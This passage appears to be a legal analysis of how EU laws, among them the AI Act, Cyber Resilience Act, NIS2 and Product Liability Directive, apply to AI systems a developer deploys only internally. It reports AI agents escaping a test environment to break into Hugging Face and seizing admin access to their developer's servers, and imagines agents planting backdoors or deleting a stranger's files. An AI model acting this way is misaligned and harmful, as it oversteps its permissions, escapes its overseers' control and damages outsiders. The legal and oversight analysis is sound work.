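The Commission could reply that breaking into another company is not testing, so the exclusion ended when the agents left the test environment. This reading would give developers a good reason to contain their tests. But Article 2(8) exempts the developer's activity, and OpenAI was still conducting a test when its agents broke in. Even if the exclusion ended then, that would not create duties for a model that nobody had placed on the market.

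OpenAI's position is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the internal model is unreleased, although MLex describes GPT-5.6 Sol that way too. The development exclusion does not cover tests on a model that customers can already use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the commercial version has, but the Commission treats such versions as one model.

This argument depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having been on the EU market by early July. OpenAI describes the model as commercially available to external users, which makes an EU release likely but does not prove one or establish its date. The AI Office can easily check whether and when the model was released in the EU.

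OpenAI could also object that the harm GPT-5.6 Sol did was too small to count as a serious incident. Running code on a server and copying a small amount of private data may not amount to serious harm to property. But the definition includes indirect harm, and agents running on the two models exchanged information during the break-in, so it is hard to separate what each model contributed.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Both claims can be true because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal model. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, the damage to Hugging Face might have been almost as bad, but the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging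 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

### The status of the internal model

When the internal model broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was clearly testing it. A few employees had also used the model for internal research, although it is unclear whether the model was a tool for that research or its subject. If they relied on its results in their work, OpenAI was using the model as well as testing it.

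This use would help the Commission only if some of it took place in the Union, because recital 97's integration rule requires the developer to put a system into service there. Even then, OpenAI could rely on the exclusion for models used in research before their release. That argument is stronger for a prototype with a few research users than for the internal agent in variant B, which writes code for products.

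The damage to Hugging Face does not bring the internal model within the Act either, because the rule on output used in the Union applies to AI systems, not models. The victim of a break-in also does not "use" the attacker's output in any ordinary sense.

The Commission's most promising argument concerns where the internal model came from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company began training the model by reinforcement learning in May and June. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful behaviour, and they normally start from a pre-trained model.

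The Commission defines a model broadly, so if the internal model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, it would count as a version of a released model and all the resulting duties would apply. OpenAI has said the two models are comparable in scale, which is consistent with a shared origin but does not establish one. OpenAI would presumably argue that a prototype with different training and no customers should count as a different model. The Commission's guidelines contradict this argument, but a court might not follow them.

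The same argument could apply to another internal-only model, whose agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, which it was preparing to release, but was trained differently after pre-training. The Commission could argue that this difference is irrelevant and that the duties for Astra already covered the internal model.

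On the known facts, OpenAI probably had to report the incident because of GPT-5.6 Sol, if the harm was serious enough. Whether it had any duties for the internal model depends mainly on that model's pre-training, which the AI Office can ask about.

### The AI Office's powers under Articles 91 to 93

The Act gives the Commission three main investigative and corrective powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office exercises them in practice. The table assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market and that the internal model counts as a separate model.

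| Power | GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: request documents and information | Applies | Applies indirectly, where the information helps to check OpenAI's duties for its released models |
| Article 92: evaluate a model and demand access to it | Applies if the information is insufficient or the Office is investigating systemic risk | Doubtful |
| Article 93: request changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Applies | Doubtful, and there is no release to restrict or withdraw |

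Article 91 is the most useful of these for internal models. It lets the Commission request from providers any additional information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act, and OpenAI is a provider because of the models it sells. OpenAI can hardly explain what GPT-5.6 Sol did in July without describing the internal model, since agents running on both took part in the same break-in. The Office can also ask about shared test environments and security measures, because weaknesses in them could affect released models too.

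This indirect route depends on the company having some model on the EU market. A developer that had never released anything in the Union and used its models only in the United States would not count as a provider, so the Office could ask it for information but could not fine it for refusing to answer.

Article 92 is harder to use because it concerns access to a particular model. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. This is plausible if the developer plans an EU release, since Article 52 already treats such a developer as a provider, but doubtful if the developer intends to keep the model internal. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so it would also have to make the model usable again before the Commission could evaluate it.

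Article 93 was evidently written for models on the market. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious concern about that risk. If the Office cannot evaluate an internal model, the Commission cannot use Article 93 to require the developer to make that model safer. The Office could still try to change the developer's general practices through its supervision of released models.

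The Commission can send a second request to a provider that does not answer the first, and then fine it, according to Euractiv.

OpenAI may avoid a fine for the break-in itself because of when it happened. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine providers only on 2 August 2026. OpenAI could argue that a fine for conduct that ended in July would be retroactive. That argument would not cover any misleading answers it gave to the August requests, or any inadequate risk management that continued after 2 August.

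To use any of these powers, the Office also has to know what to ask about. Besides its complaint tool for the public, the Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, as Yicai reports. For internal models, this tool may matter more than the power to demand documents, because employees can reveal a model or an incident that no outsider has noticed.

In November, several civil-society organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies declare, according to Uuk. The RubyGems case supports the second request, since the companies' disclosures did not reveal that incident.

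### What the Commission has decided

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was "currently assessing" them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin as early as December. The Commission had not announced any fine or any finding that either company had broken the Act.

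It had also left the main legal questions open. It had accepted OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident without publicly deciding whether the law required one, and it had not said whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident. It had not published a position on whether the research exclusions cover a model that escapes from a test, or on whether OpenAI had duties for the internal model.

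The European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement. If the panel formally warns the AI Office of a systemic risk, the Office can use that warning as grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

A formal investigation would take time. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 governs evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation includes rules on preliminary findings, the company's written observations and its access to the file. OpenAI could therefore contest the Commission's view of the internal model before any decision and challenge a fine in court afterwards.

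## The Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a computer security failure, and the EU has a separate law on software security. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe where no more specific law does. Own use can bring an internal system under the AI Act, but it does not bring one under either of these laws.

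### Products with digital elements

According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a product must meet three conditions to fall under the Act:

- It is a "product with digital elements", which means "a software or hardware product and its remote data processing solutions".
- A business makes it available on the EU market.
- Its intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection, direct or indirect, to a device or network.

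The internal agent works over the company's network, so it has a data connection, as almost all software does. The Commission treats even an offline text editor as having one, because the computer it runs on can connect to others. The agent is also software in the Act's sense, "the part of an electronic information system which consists of computer code", although one could argue about the model inside it, which consists mostly of numbers. But the Act also requires that the product be supplied to somebody else, and the internal agent is not.

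In its FAQs, the Commission applies the Blue Guide's own-use exception and confirms that nothing in the Cyber Resilience Act displaces it. Its example, development and configuration tools that a manufacturer builds for its own use, is close to the internal agent. These tools stay outside the Act unless the manufacturer places them on the market as separate products.

Commission staff wrote the FAQs, which do not represent the Commission's official position. But the law firm CMS reaches the same conclusion in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, using the example of an insurer that builds a claims-management application for its own operations.

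According to recital 16, a product that a public administration develops "exclusively for its own use" is not made available on the market. The recital does not mention private companies, but this is only weak evidence that the Act covers software they develop for their own use. The Act applies only to products that someone supplies, which excludes software that a company keeps to itself. The legislators probably singled out public bodies because the rest of the recital is about services that such bodies provide at cost.

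### Software that runs on the user's side

On 27 July 2026, the Commission published about 80 pages of guidance on the Act. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, describes the guidance as adopted, but *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that formal adoption must wait for the translations. Either way, the guidance is not binding, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow it.

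Under the guidance, a company places standalone software on the market when it has finished making the software and first supplies it commercially for distribution or use in the EU. Later downloads of the same version are not new placings. The Commission explained in a March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), that a manufacturer offering a program for download has in effect supplied "a virtually infinite number of copies" at once. If one customer buys version 1.0.0 on 1 January and another buys a slightly updated version 1.0.1 on 30 January, both copies were placed on the market on 1 January. The Blue Guide gives each printer its own date, and this approach avoids the difficulty of doing the same for each copy of a program.

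An update counts as a new placing on the market only if it is a "substantial modification", for example because it changes the program's purpose or increases the security risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

Orrick adds that the Commission treats variants with different components, configurations or functions as distinct products. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission tends to treat different versions as one model. A company might sell a coding agent and give its own staff a version with more tools and wider permissions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act these are probably two products, and selling one does not bring the other within the Act.

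The software must also run on the user's side. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app installed on a user's phone is a product, while a web application opened only in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. The March draft was less clear because it mentioned remote access alongside downloads when explaining how companies supply software.

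For frontier AI, this limit may matter as much as the missing rule on own use. Companies usually run their most capable models on servers they control and give customers access over the internet. A chatbot used only in a browser is outside the Act, even if millions of people pay for it. In variant D, where the developer releases the model after six months of internal use, the release might therefore have no consequences under the Act. If the developer also offers a desktop or phone app, the app is a product, and some of the servers behind it come within the Act too.

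### Remote data processing

The Cyber Resilience Act covers those servers as "remote data processing" if they meet two conditions in Article 3(2). The manufacturer must have designed and developed the software, or had this done under its responsibility, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without the processing. Recital 11 explains that the Act includes such processing because a manufacturer should secure the whole product, whether the data is on the user's device or on the manufacturer's own machines.

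The Commission's March draft illustrates the limits with a banking app. The bank's interface layer, which receives the app's requests and checks the customer's identity, is part of the product, but the transaction ledger is not, because it never communicates with the app directly. The bank must still assess the risk that a compromised ledger poses to the app. By analogy, the servers that run a model for customers of a desktop app are part of that app, but the systems the developer uses to train the next model are not.

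A coding agent normally falls outside remote data processing, because the program it helped to write still works when the agent is off. According to Orrick, the Commission's final guidance makes this clearer by excluding a manufacturer's internal systems, including personnel systems and CI/CD pipelines (the automated tools that test new code and prepare it for release). An internal coding agent does much the same work as such a pipeline and often runs inside one.

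The position changes if customers' software depends on the agent while they use it. Suppose the developer adds a help button to its desktop program that sends each question to the agent and displays the answer. The program now has a function that fails without the agent, so the Act covers the part of the system that handles these questions, though the agent is then no longer purely internal.

### The agent in Dublin

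In variant B, staff in Dublin use the agent. If their office is a branch of the American company, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply, because the branch and the company are one legal person and so there is no supply. The AI Act very likely does cover the agent's use there.

An Irish subsidiary is a harder case because its parent can supply a product to it. If the subsidiary's engineers open the agent in a browser, the software still runs on the parent's side and is not a product. If they install a command-line program that sends tasks to servers in the United States, the program could be a product and the servers could count as its remote data processing.

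The parent could reply that it does not supply the program in the course of a commercial activity, and that it is not the manufacturer because a manufacturer under the Act must market the product under its own name or trademark. Charging the subsidiary for the program, as corporate groups often do for tax reasons, would weaken the first argument, because recital 15 treats charging a price as a sign of commercial supply. The parent would probably still win, because nobody outside the group can obtain the program.

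It could also describe the program as unfinished. Under Article 4(3), manufacturers may supply non-compliant software for a limited testing period if they label it clearly. According to the preamble, they should assess the risks first. This would suit a trial of a few weeks but not a tool the Dublin office relies on every day.

If an authority did apply the Act, the parent would have to protect the program against attackers, fix its vulnerabilities and document its security. These duties are useful, but they concern weaknesses in the program and would not require the parent to find out what a highly capable agent might do when it works as designed.

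### Code that the agent writes

In variant C, the agent stays in the United States and writes code for a product that the developer sells in the EU. If that product is a program that customers install, the developer is its manufacturer and is responsible for all of it, including the parts its employees did not write. The table lists the main duties, with dates from the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline.

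| Duty | Applies from | Effect on code that the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Includes holes in programs already on sale |
| Assess the risks, and design and develop the product securely | 11 December 2027 | The developer has to consider how the code came about and how it checks the code |
| Supply the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 | The developer must fix the holes it knows of before release |
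| Handle vulnerabilities throughout the support period | 11 December 2027 | The developer must repair the code even after it has retired the agent |

The reporting duty has therefore begun. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to supply more detail, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Once a fix exists, the manufacturer has 14 days to submit a final report. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the duty continues after support for the product ends, but that a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September.

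The 24-hour reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware, which the Commission takes to mean that an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. If a company uses an agent to watch for attacks, the agent might identify one on Friday night and the first employee might not read the alert until Monday morning. A company that leaves the assessment to the agent can hardly claim that it was unaware until then. The reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware, so the company's own logs would be the main evidence.

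Some incidents that must be reported under the Cyber Resilience Act begin inside the company. The Act's preamble describes a severe incident as one that affects a manufacturer's development, production or maintenance and could increase the risk to users, such as malicious code in the channel for security updates. If an internal AI agent put a backdoor into an update, the developer would probably have to report it, even though the Act does not cover the agent itself.

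From December 2027, the requirements in Annex I apply as well. The *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* call for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks" and for products without known exploitable vulnerabilities. An unnoticed flaw that the agent introduced is not "known". But the general requirement also covers how the manufacturer designs, develops and produces the product, so a developer that released thousands of lines of agent-written code without review would struggle to show that its process suited the risk.

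Under recital 34, manufacturers should take care with third-party components in proportion to the risk, for example by checking a component's update history or running extra tests. A developer is responsible for code its own agent writes, as it is for code its engineers write, and the agent's code is not a third-party component. But if the agent adds an open-source package to the program, as coding agents often do, the developer must check that package.

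The support period could be the most demanding part. It must last at least five years, unless customers will probably use the product for less time. Frontier developers replace their agents far more often, so by the fourth year the company may have to use a newer agent to repair code written entirely by an earlier one.

A program on sale before 11 December 2027 is exempt from these main duties until it undergoes a substantial modification. If an agent adds new features every week, such a modification is likely to happen early. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, a statement by an industry group, reports that only the modified part must then comply.

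None of this makes the agent itself a regulated product. Article 1 in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* governs the work that goes into a program by setting requirements for "the design, development and production" of products. The developer can meet these requirements by restricting the agent's permissions, or by leaving the agent unrestricted and having people and scanning tools check everything it writes. An authority can require the developer to correct or withdraw an insecure program, but the Act gives it no power to restrict the agent.

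This arrangement is reasonable for security holes in products, since customers need a program to be secure, however it was written. But it does not protect against harm that bypasses the product. OpenAI's internal model attacked Hugging Face directly, not through software that OpenAI had sold to it. The Cyber Resilience Act would have imposed no duties on OpenAI for that model even if all the Act's provisions had applied in July 2026.

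### Security duties on organisations under NIS2

Recital 11 states that the rules on remote processing do not require measures to protect a manufacturer's networks as a whole. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 does require such measures, because it places security duties on organisations in listed sectors rather than on products. These organisations must manage the risks to the systems they use for their operations and services, whether they bought the software or built it. AI development is not a listed sector, but cloud computing is, and recital 12 confirms that this includes software as a service from medium-sized or larger companies. A frontier developer that offers its models to European customers over the internet therefore probably falls under NIS2.

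Its security duties could then cover an internal agent with access to the systems behind that service. Because the duties apply to the organisation, they might cover the agent even in variant A, where nobody in the EU uses it, if the developer sells some other cloud service there. A developer without customers or operations in the EU would have no such duties.

NIS2 is therefore better suited to internal deployment than the Cyber Resilience Act, but only for security risks. It addresses problems such as an agent taking control of its developer's servers, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July. An agent that secretly gave its successor harmful goals might not damage any network. The two laws also overlap for cloud services that support a product, and the Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the Commission's guidance has not resolved this overlap.

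### Consumer products and services

The General Product Safety Regulation (Regulation 2023/988) has applied since 13 December 2024. It defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that someone supplies or makes available, paid or free. The item must be intended for consumers or "likely, under reasonably foreseeable conditions, to be used by consumers". Consumers are people acting outside their trade or profession. A manufacturer cannot avoid the Regulation just by labelling a product as professional. For example, a ladder for builders is covered if households are likely to buy it.

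The Regulation does not govern services themselves, but its definition of a product includes items supplied "in the context of providing a service". A cot that a hotel lends to a family is a product, even though the hotel sells accommodation. The preamble extends this to products that consumers are directly exposed to during a service. The Regulation excludes vehicles and rides that the service provider operates, such as buses.

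Where a specific EU law sets safety requirements for a product, the General Product Safety Regulation applies only to the risks that law leaves out. The European Commission explains that a product can fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers its cybersecurity, and the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers other dangers that no product-specific law addresses. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a "safety net" for product-related AI systems that are not high-risk.

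The General Product Safety Regulation does not catch internal systems that the other laws miss. It only fills gaps in the risks that those laws cover, and it applies no earlier than they do, because it too requires someone to place a product on the market or make it available there. The recital in the AI Act is slightly misleading on this point, since it refers to systems being safe when "placed on the market or put into service", and the Regulation has no trigger for putting into service.

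### The dispute over standalone software

Lawyers disagree about whether an "item" under the General Product Safety Regulation can be software that comes without a device. Before proposing the Regulation, the Commission said in its 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence that it was an open question whether EU product safety law covered standalone software outside a few sectors. The Regulation's final definition of a product still does not mention such software.

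The best argument that the General Product Safety Regulation does not cover software is that it does not expressly include it. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both do, so EU legislators know how to include software. Some of the Regulation's duties also suit physical goods better, such as putting a batch or serial number on the product or its packaging.

However, the word "item" does not require a physical object. Under the Regulation, companies must also consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when they assess its safety, wording that would naturally fit an AI app. And Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act applies parts of the Regulation to products with digital elements, a category that includes standalone software. This slightly favours reading the Regulation as covering standalone software, although Article 11 would still have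 a purpose if the Regulation covered only hardware.

The dispute over whether standalone software is a product could matter in variant C. Suppose the agent writes code for a fitness app, and a mistake in the code leads users with heart problems to exercise dangerously hard. This is not a cybersecurity risk, because no attacker is involved. If standalone software is a product, the developer must make the app safe under the General Product Safety Regulation, unless a more specific law, such as the one on medical devices, already covers the danger. Either way, the regulation does not cover the agent that wrote the code.

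### No supply and no consumers

The internal agent falls outside the General Product Safety Regulation for two independent reasons. Its developer does not supply it on the market, and its users are not consumers, because they use it in their jobs. Even if a court held that the American parent had supplied the agent to its Irish subsidiary, the Regulation would not apply, because only professionals are likely to use the agent.

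Private use by staff, unlike use for work alone, could weaken the second reason. An engineer in Dublin who uses the agent at the weekend to plan a diet is acting outside her profession. If the company knows about this and allows it, consumer use is arguably foreseeable. The company would then have to rely on the lack of supply, and the Blue Guide's example of computers supplied to employees would count somewhat against that argument, particularly if the company offered the agent as a staff benefit.

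An internal agent is more likely to reach consumers through customer service. If a support worker asks the agent for advice and then writes to the customer, the customer deals only with the worker. If the agent chats with customers directly, they are exposed to it during a service, and it would be hard to call the deployment internal. The Regulation might then apply, subject to the dispute over software.

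### Whether the legislators considered internal use

The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses software that stays inside an organisation. It states that a public body's own software is not made available on the market, and it excludes the general security of a manufacturer's networks from its rules on remote processing. Recital 18, on open-source software, refers to a "clear distinction between the development and supply phases". The Act's focus on supply is therefore deliberate and not only a definition copied from the New Legislative Framework.

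They seem to have thought of internal software as a matter of the organisation's own security, which NIS2 already covered. That was sensible for a claims-management application, but it is less convincing for a coding agent that could harm outsiders without any defect in a product. The Act's article on AI covers the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems that are themselves products under the Act, not AI that companies use to make products.

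The omission of own use seems less deliberate in the General Product Safety Regulation. Its definition of a product closely follows the one in the 2001 directive it replaced, which already depended on supply and on likely use by consumers. The legislators updated the law for online marketplaces and connected products but kept that test. Adding own use would have changed little for internal AI, because staff who use such systems at work are not consumers, and employment law governs their safety at work.

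## The Product Liability Directive

Own use falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation, but the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly mentions it. Under the directive, claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

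The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and names software as a product, which was uncertain under the old law. Its preamble includes programs that run in the cloud, so an agent that staff open in a browser is as much a product as one they install, unlike under the Cyber Resilience Act. The preamble excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". The internal agent is working software and therefore a product, but the code it writes becomes a product only as part of a program that runs.

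The Directive also does not distinguish between AI systems and general-purpose models. The developer is liable for the whole agent, including the model inside it, so liability does not depend on whether the model is on the market in its own right.

### Dates and national laws

The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to cover only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product first sold that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this one-day gap in May.

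An agent that staff in Dublin first used in November 2026 is initially covered by the old law. The new law would apply after a "substantial modification", because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change came through a software update or the system's own learning. Replacing the underlying model with a much more capable one could count as such a modification. The developer might respond that it had foreseen such upgrades in its initial risk assessment, which can prevent a change from counting as substantial.

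Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung* ("New product liability"), reported on 4 December that Austria's consultation on a draft law had ended on 12 November but that its parliament had not yet received a government bill. A delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a private person generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. The relevant law for the agent in Dublin is therefore Irish law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it.

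Member states may not adopt stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's unless it expressly allows this, so the definitions of own use and first use should be the same throughout the EU.

### First use by the maker

Article 4(9) defines putting into service as a product's first use in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity". It covers only products not already placed on the market. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it does not require a supply or an intended purpose. A developer therefore cannot avoid this definition by arguing that it is unable to supply itself, or that an undocumented internal tool has no intended purpose.

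The definition of manufacturer covers anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", as well as those who develop a product or put their name on one. The own-use wording is strictly redundant, because a company that builds a tool for itself already develops a product, but it is evidence that the legislators wanted makers to be liable for products they keep. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, the Commission's 2022 proposal already contained both this wording and the same definition of putting into service, so neither was a late compromise.

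If putting into service required an outside user, the limb on own use would have almost no effect. A developer could still argue for a narrow reading, because the definition covers first use "whether in return for payment or free of charge". That wording suggests that the drafters imagined a user who might pay, and nobody pays to use their own tool. Recital 26 also applies the concept "where relevant" and mentions lifts, machinery and medical devices, not software. But those products are examples, and the article itself has no such limit.

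The argument that there is no "commercial activity" is more promising for a pure research project. It does not help much with the internal agent, which writes code for a company that sells software. Under Recital 26, even products made for a publicly funded service count as having an economic or business character.

### The defence that the product never went on the market or into service

Under Article 11(1)(a), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer suits internal systems, because outsiders cannot know who has used them.

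A developer with American staff and no European offices could probably prove this from its access logs, but a single business trip could undermine that proof. The Directive requires only a first commercial use in the Union, whereas the AI Act requires the developer to have supplied the agent for use there. An employee who uses the agent for an hour's work in a Paris hotel meets the Directive's condition. A court might find this use too slight, but a careful company would block access from Europe.

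According to recital 49, the defence protects a manufacturer if someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. A developer would therefore not be liable under the Directive if thieves copied its internal model and ran it in the Union.

Other defences are weaker for internal software. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product was placed on the market or put into service. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and an internal agent always remains under its developer's control.

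Manufacturers can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not just what the manufacturer knew, and it covers the whole period during which the manufacturer controls the product. The defence may therefore be less useful for AI systems than it looks, even though their makers often cannot predict what they will do. If staff discover in the third month that the agent ignores access limits, the developer can hardly plead ignorance about damage in the fifth. Member states may also abolish this defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

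### *Veedfald*: a fluid made and used inside a hospital system

The 1985 directive had a similar defence for producers who had not "put the product into circulation", a phrase it did not define. The leading case on internal use is *Veedfald* (2001), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Communities.

Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark in November 1990. After the kidney was removed, staff flushed it with a fluid to prepare it for transplant. The fluid was defective and blocked an artery, which made the kidney unusable. The dispensary of another hospital had made the fluid for use at Skejby, and the same public authority owned both hospitals.

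The authority argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation because it had made the fluid only for internal use, the patient had not intended to buy it, and it had never left the "sphere of control" of the dispensary and the doctors. The Court rejected this argument, holding that exemptions from liability must be interpreted strictly and that a product is in circulation when its maker uses it while providing a specific medical service. It made no difference whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it, and public funding did not remove the economic character of the activity.

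Under *Veedfald*, therefore, a product can create liability even while it stays with its maker. The Court relied, however, on the fact that a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to be treated. Customers of an AI company are in a similar position if the company uses an unreleased system to process their tax returns or medical scans. They never receive the system, but they enter its maker's sphere of control, and it would be odd if they had a claim only when the company had bought the system from someone else.

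The internal coding agent is less like the hospital's fluid, because it serves no customer directly. Employees enter their employer's sphere of control, but they come to work, not to receive a service. A stranger whom the agent harms over the internet has not entered that sphere. Under the 1985 directive, a court could have ruled for or against either group. The new definition of putting into service avoids the question because it depends on where the product was first used, not on the victim's relationship with the maker.

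Developers might also cite the judgment for models under test, because the Court noted that the old directive did not cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture was complete. This would help a developer whose employee had secretly run an unfinished model. It would help much less if the company had ordered the test, because the producer would then have intended the use. The new Directive has no general research exclusion like those in the AI Act, so a commercial test in Dublin could well be a first use.

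### *O'Byrne*: when a product leaves production

Five years later, in *Declan O'Byrne gegen Sanofi Pasteur MSD Ltd* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Communities gave a definition that at first sight favours developers. The case concerned a child who suffered severe injury after a vaccination in the United Kingdom on 3 November 1992.

A French company had made the vaccine and sent it to its wholly owned English subsidiary, which received it on 22 September 1992. The subsidiary later sold part of the consignment to the UK health ministry. The family's lawyers first sued the subsidiary, believing it was the producer, and sued the French parent only on 7 October 2002. Claims expired ten years after the product went into circulation. The claim against the parent was therefore about two weeks late if that period started with the transfer to the subsidiary, but in time if it started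 only with the later sale.

In *O'Byrne*, the Court held that a product goes into circulation when it leaves the production process and enters a marketing process in the form in which the producer offers it to the public. The internal agent never enters a marketing process, so a developer could cite the case to argue that software it keeps in-house is never in circulation.

However, the Court adopted that definition to interpret the ten-year limit, which it called neutral because it serves legal certainty for both sides. It contrasted that limit with the exemptions from liability, which it had interpreted strictly in *Veedfald* to protect injured people. The hospital in *Veedfald* had not offered its fluid to the public in any ordinary sense either, and it was still liable. *O'Byrne* is therefore a poor basis for the defence, even under the old directive.

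The Court's reasoning on corporate groups is more relevant to an Irish subsidiary. According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' press release *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-127/04* (2006), transferring a product to a closely linked subsidiary might not put it into circulation if the subsidiary is in reality part of the manufacturing process. The companies' separate legal personality and the subsidiary's payment of an invoice are not decisive. The Court left the assessment to national courts.

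This approach differs from the Blue Guide's, under which a toy can be on the market as soon as the manufacturer sends it to its own distribution branch. Under the old law, the difference could have decided a claim about the agent, because its transfer from California might not have put it into circulation if the engineers in Dublin helped to develop it. Under the new Directive, the victim has a claim to pursue either way. The parent has placed the agent on the market if the transfer is a supply on the market, and otherwise the first working use in Dublin puts the agent into service.

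### Deleted photographs

Suppose staff in Dublin start using the agent in January 2027, and Ireland has put the Directive into national law. In March, an engineer there asks the agent to find storage for an experiment. The agent uses a password it found online to enter the private cloud account of a teacher in Cork, and deletes her only copy of twenty years of family photographs.

The developer is a manufacturer, and the use in Dublin has put the agent into service, so the defence under Article 11(1)(a) fails. The Directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The teacher can therefore claim the cost of recovering the files, and Januschewsky notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. Whether the teacher receives anything for the emotional loss depends on Irish law.

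The test of public expectations is objective, so people can expect software not to break into their accounts even if they have never heard of it. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer would have a stronger defence if the engineer had deliberately ordered the deletion, because the fault might then lie with the engineer, not the product.

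Articles 9 and 10 make the teacher's claim easier to prove. Once she has shown that it is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that the agent was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage, without explaining how the agent works.

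Another presumption applies if a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage that occurred, including legal requirements to keep logs. Light regulation also makes compensation somewhat harder to obtain, because the AI Act imposes so few requirements on a coding agent that this presumption would help her little.

She may also struggle to find a defendant in Ireland. If the Dublin office is a branch, it is part of the developer. If it is a subsidiary that only uses the agent, the manufacturer is the American parent. The Directive normally makes an importer liable as well, but an importer is someone who places a foreign product on the EU market, which a mere user does not do. She could sue the parent, or its authorised representative in the Union if it has one for the agent.

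The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it is.

| Changed fact | Claim under the Directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the agent only in California | Probably fails | The developer can prove that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service in the Union |
| The photographs belong to a company | Fails | Only natural persons, meaning human beings, can claim for their damage |
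| The teacher also uses the photographs in her lessons | Fails | The Directive excludes data that people use even partly for work |
| The agent ruins her laptop, which she uses at home and at work | Can succeed | The Directive excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional |
| The agent publishes the photographs without deleting them | Fails | A leak is not destruction or corruption of data, though data protection law may give her a claim |
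| A free backup restores every photograph | Little or nothing to recover | She has suffered no material loss from the deletion |

### First use in California

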